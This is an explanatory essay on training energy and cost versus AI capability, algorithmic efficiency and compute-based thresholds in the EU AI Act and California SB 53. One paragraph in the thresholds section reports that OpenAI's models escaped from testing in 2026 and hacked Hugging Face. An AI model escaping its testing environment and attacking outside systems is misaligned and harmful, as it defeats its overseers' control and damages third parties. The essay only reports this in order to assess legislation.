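Altman's comparison was about energy. Growing up takes about 17 megawatt-hours of food energy, assuming an average of 2,000 kilocalories (about 2.3 kilowatt-hours) a day for 20 years.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. The estimate includes cooling and other equipment, and assumes 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, a figure based on xAI's rather vague public statements. Food containing the same amount of energy would feed about 18,000 people from birth to age 20.

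People need more than food, however. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States uses about 81,000 kilowatt-hours of energy per person each year, including industry, heating and transport. Twenty years of that is 1.6 gigawatt-hours, so the training run used as much energy as about 190 American upbringings. Power stations also lose energy when they turn gas into electricity. If they lose half, the fuel burned for the training run equals nearer 380 upbringings. That is about a fiftieth of the 18,000 we get by counting food alone.

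Epoch AI puts the cost of xAI's training run at $490 million. If it costs $500,000 to raise and educate a graduate, the same money would have paid for about a thousand graduates. Unlike a graduate, though, a trained model can be copied.

Altman thinks the fair comparison is the energy each side needs to answer a question once trained, and that AI has probably already caught up on this measure. In June 2025 he put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, and Epoch AI separately estimated 0.3 for a typical query. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, and so uses 0.34 watt-hours in about 13 seconds. On these figures, he is right about most questions that require any thought. A query uses much more energy when the model reads long documents or reasons at length.

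We can also spread the energy used to train a model or feed a child over the work that follows. If people use a model a trillion times, each answer's share of the 310 gigawatt-hours of training energy is 0.31 watt-hours, and generating the answer brings the total to about 0.65. For a person who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years, each working hour's share of childhood food is about 236 watt-hours, and the hour itself adds 97. An hour of human work therefore uses as much energy as about 500 answers. If people used the model only a billion times, each answer's share of the training energy would be 310 watt-hours, and an hour of human work would use about as much energy as one answer.

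Training a network can take less energy than this. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate about language models in linguistics, estimates that training a small research model at home takes about 36 cents' worth of electricity, roughly as much as baking a cake. At 18 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is slightly less energy than a person eats in a day. The huge electricity bills come from training much larger models on much more text so that they can do things a small model cannot.

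### What both sides inherit

If we counted the 100 billion ancestors Altman mentions only toward the energy needed to produce a person, they would far outweigh every other item. Feeding each of them for 20 years would take more energy than five million training runs like Grok 4's. But a model depends on the same ancestors, because people wrote the text it learns from and designed the chips it runs on. If we count human history at all, we should count it for both people and models.

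The same goes for culture more generally. *Reading Without a Reader* points out that writing is only about five thousand years old and that every child has to be taught it. Even splitting a spoken word into its separate sounds, which seems natural to readers, depends on this teaching. Adults who never learned to read fail at tasks of this kind, while similar adults who learned late in life pass. A schoolchild can learn in a few months the calculus that took mathematicians centuries and a great many failed attempts to develop, and nobody thinks less of the child for that. If a vast search by others ruled out credit for an ability, it would rule out credit for most of what people learn at school.

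Schools also put lessons in a sensible order, but the evidence suggests that this isn't why children need so much less data than models, at least for language. Frank cites experiments in which ordering a model's training text from simple to difficult brought no improvement, and notes that parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level.

People and models draw on the same history, so it cancels out of the comparison, but they need different amounts of text to absorb it. For models trained from scratch, the difference is at least several hundredfold, even if we assume an infinitely large model or apply the best recent savings to the smallest estimate in the table of training tokens. The driving and energy ratios are much less stable, because they change by factors of thousands when we include a teenager's childhood or spread a training run over its users. A person also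 takes in more raw sensory data than a model does. A critic can therefore say with some confidence that models need far more text than people do to learn a language from nothing. Anyone who says that a trained model needs more examples than a person to learn something new has to specify whether the model learns from the prompt or by changing its weights.

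## Whether the cost of training measures capability

The cost of training a model is weak evidence of its capability, meaning what it can achieve on a kind of task within a stated budget. Testing the model is far more informative, just as an employer learns more about whether a graduate can do calculus by setting a problem than by asking what it cost to raise and educate them. It is therefore a mistake for enthusiasts to cite a huge training bill as proof of a model's power, or for critics to cite it as a reason to discount the model's results.

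### The same ability at different prices

Suppose a developer trains a model for $100 million. A rival follows the same recipe with the same data, but its software performs every calculation twice and discards one of the results. The rival pays $200 million and ends up with the same weights. Both models assign the same probability to every token in every text, so no test of their answers could tell them apart, and the extra $100 million made no difference to capability.

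Copying weakens the link between cost and ability even further. Anyone who downloads a published model gets all its abilities for the cost of storing it. We could reasonably count the original's training cost as part of the copy's, but then we have to know where the file came from. Someone who bought the file from a thief, with no record of its origin, could still find out what the model can do by testing it.

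Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), distillation and other ways of reusing models can produce comparable capabilities with substantially less computation. If training the large model cost $100 million and distilling it cost another $1 million, it isn't clear whether the small model cost $1 million or $101 million. It is even less clear if ten developers distil the same large model. Whichever figure we choose, we still have to test the small model to find out how much of the large model's ability it learned.

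A large training budget also doesn't guarantee a capable model. A $100 million run with a serious bug in its data might produce a model that can barely write a sentence.

### What the bill does indicate

Training cost is more informative about models that don't exist yet. If a developer spent $100 million to reach some level of skill, a competitor who starts from scratch with the same methods should expect to pay about as much, and anyone who wants to exceed that level should expect to pay more.

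We can estimate how much more from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. Among models that share a recipe, capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation:

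C = k × log F + b

where C is the model's capability, F is the number of operations used in training (each roughly one addition or multiplication), k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the recipe. The logarithm is the natural one. Three families of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 to the score. Getting from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's with no improvement in the recipe would have taken e^(1.05/0.168), or about 500 times as much computation.

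The cost of training also shows who can afford to build a model. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a cost of about $2 per H100 chip-hour. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Many governments but few universities could afford that.

But the final training run is only part of what it costs to enter the field. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending would have paid for about 70 runs of 10^26 operations. Much of it presumably went on serving customers, but some will have gone on experiments that a newcomer would have to repeat or learn about from others.

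Finally, the amount of compute used in training can show how good a learning method is, provided that someone has measured the result separately. Suppose two models have a capability of 2.0, but one took 10^25 operations to train and the other 10^26. By the formula, the recipe that used less compute is better by 0.39. The extra compute counts against the method here, whereas someone who knew nothing else about the two models would take it as a sign of greater capability. Chollet's definition of intelligence similarly divides skill by experience. Nobody can calculate a ratio from its denominator alone, so even people who define intelligence as efficiency need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the resources used in training.

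### How quickly the link loosens

Training recipes keep improving, so the same money produces a more capable model each year. Among the models that led in capability, Ho and colleagues found that b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. At that average rate, better recipes account for a factor of roughly 70 of the 500 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and extra computation accounts for only about seven. When Ho and colleagues looked instead at the models with the best recipes at each date, the yearly factor was about nine.

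The estimate of six is shaky, mainly because k differs so much between the three Llama families.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in computation needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A low k means adding computation improves capability only a little, so better methods have to explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the figure from Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. They did exclude distilled models, because the final training run accounts for only part of the computation used to produce them.

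*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier, lower estimate of about threefold gains a year from better algorithms and another 1.3-fold from cheaper hardware. The two gains multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out. An ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.7 million in three years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about $210,000 if they improve sixfold. A small firm could afford what had been a large company's project in either case, but the two forecasts differ by a factor of eight after three years.

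The lower figure may also be too optimistic for the small firm. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but a factor of 4 at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, some of the savings disappear as the run shrinks, whereas the formula assumes they are the same at every size.

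Much of a model's ability can also come from what happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Judging by their pretraining losses, the two were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Ho and colleagues, on their own scale, put GPT-4o at 1.77 and o3 at 2.51. If the training method stayed the same, closing a gap of that size would take about 80 times as much computation.

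Outsiders seldom know how much computation went into training a leading model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), also quotes the remark that "in many cases they used considerably less", and adds that the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10^26 for one line of Claude models, replied with a lower estimate. Nesov also noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

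That caveat is fair, and 10^26 operations is still an enormous amount of computation. The disclosure doesn't show that computation has stopped mattering, but it does show that even well-informed outsiders can be wrong several-fold about how much computation went into training a model. This is another reason not to infer the model's capability from that amount.

### Why laws use it anyway

Legislators nevertheless use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text current to 27 July 2026). The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in that category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must amend the threshold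 when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved.

The Act's recitals explain its provisions, and Recital 111, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes training computation as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The total includes computation used to generate synthetic data, so a developer who distils a model has to count at least part of the computation used to produce the examples.

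California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to change the definitions. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

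The great advantage of computation is that developers know the figure before training, when there is no model to test yet. Large training runs take planning, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that providers allocate the computing resources beforehand. They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. SB 53 similarly directs the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Computation does well on all three criteria, while capability does badly on advance application and not much better on the others.

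Defenders of thresholds rely on this advantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold can trigger a risk assessment before training starts and spare smaller developers the burden of one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests of dangerous capabilities can miss failures nobody has thought of. It proposes pausing development when computation reaches a threshold, and using the tests to set that threshold.

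Critics mainly argue that training-compute thresholds go out of date almost as soon as they are set. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". If a model needs 10^26 operations today, a developer could match it with 10^25 in about 15 months if methods improve sixfold a year, or in about 25 months if they improve threefold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining, and a model can become more capable with no further training if its user lets it reason for longer or make more attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training computation and none to computation in use.

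Kaplan's figures strengthen this case considerably. Under SB 53's wording, a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", even if it was among the best in the world when it came out. The LessWrong post calls the news "really bad" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. If an ability used to take 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods cut that by a factor of three, it still takes 10^26. This is correct for now, but another year of similar savings would lower the figure again, and monitors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

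*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from testing in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that the company then asked California to strengthen SB 53. The law had not applied to the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is weaker evidence against computation thresholds than it may seem, because the threshold may not be why the law didn't apply. Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a break-in without such consequences could fall outside the law however much computation the model had used.

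Some legislators prefer to set the limit in dollars. A Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A dollar limit loosens even faster than a limit on operations, because a fixed sum buys more computation every year. At a growth rate of 1.3 times a year, it buys about 2.2 times as much after three years. Both kinds of limit would also apply sooner to a developer that runs every calculation twice than to an efficient rival with the identical model.

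OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss instead. Each developer would commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is a better measure than cost in one respect, because two models with identical weights have the same loss, whatever their makers paid. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

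*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) probably takes the most sensible position. It recommends that governments not rely on training computation alone, and suggests that it may work best as a simple first filter. Health services use age this way when they decide whom to invite for cancer screening. Age is easy to check, but some people below the cut-off are ill, and no doctor would operate on the basis of age alone. The filter does harm only if nobody examines the people it leaves out. California may be moving in this direction. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment.

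### Success against budget

If training cost is a poor measure of capability, a single test score is not ideal either. The same model can do much better when it reasons for longer, which is why Ho and colleagues list GPT-5 with its reasoning setting. Their scores also leave out price and speed. A fuller report would plot the share of tasks a system completes at each budget per task. The budget should include failed attempts and checking.

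In this example, System A completes 90% of tasks when it can spend $1,000 on each, but only 10% when it can spend $1. System B completes 40% at either budget. If A improves by the same amount with every tenfold increase in its budget, it gains about 27 percentage points each time and matches B at about $13. The last two columns show the budget divided by the success rate, assuming that each system spends its whole budget on every task.

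| Budget per task | A succeeds | B succeeds | A's cost per success | B's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | 40% | $10 | $2.50 |
| $13 | 40% | 40% | $33 | $33 |
| $1,000 | 90% | 40% | $1,111 | $2,500 |

So neither system is better at every budget. B would rank first in a test at $1 and A in a test at $1,000, much as METR's comparison of AI agents and experts gave different results at two hours and at 32 hours. Averaging the two scores would put A ahead by 50% to 40% and hide that B is four times as likely to succeed on a small budget.

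The shape of the curve also shows whether more spending would help. With $1,000, B could attempt a task a thousand times at $1 each. If the attempts were independent and B could identify a correct answer, it would almost never fail. Since it stays at 40%, either it keeps failing on the same tasks or it can't identify which of its answers are right. Spending more will improve A's results but not B's.

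Which system to use depends on what a success is worth. Suppose A costs $1,000 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while B costs $1 and succeeds 40% of the time. A buyer who chooses A pays an extra $999 for an extra 50 percentage points of success, so A is the better buy only if each completed task is worth more than about $2,000. Criminals face a similar choice. With $10,000, they could use A against ten targets and expect to break into nine, or use B against 10,000 and expect to break into 4,000. But if they wanted to break into one particular bank, they would choose A.

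The curve doesn't include training cost, so a model and its copy have the same curve. But it does change with prices. If computing became ten times cheaper, A would reach 40% at about $1.30 instead of $13 without having improved. Developers should therefore report tokens, time and number of attempts as well as dollars. They can publish the training cost next to the curve for readers whose questions it helps answer.

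| Question | Cost that bears on it | What the training cost adds |
|---|---|---|
| Is it intelligent? | The data and attempts it needs for an unfamiliar task (on Legg and Hutter's definition, only attempts that use up its chances of reward) | Evidence of how good the learning method was, once someone has measured the skill separately |
| Is it worth using? | The price of each success, including failures and checking | For the developer, a share of the bill for each use, which is small if the model is popular |
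| Is it dangerous? | What an attacker would pay for each success, including the cost of getting hold of the model | An early and rough sign of which models to test first |
| Who can build it? | The price of training it with today's methods, plus experiments and staff, or of distilling an existing model | A starting estimate, which goes out of date as methods improve and chips get cheaper |
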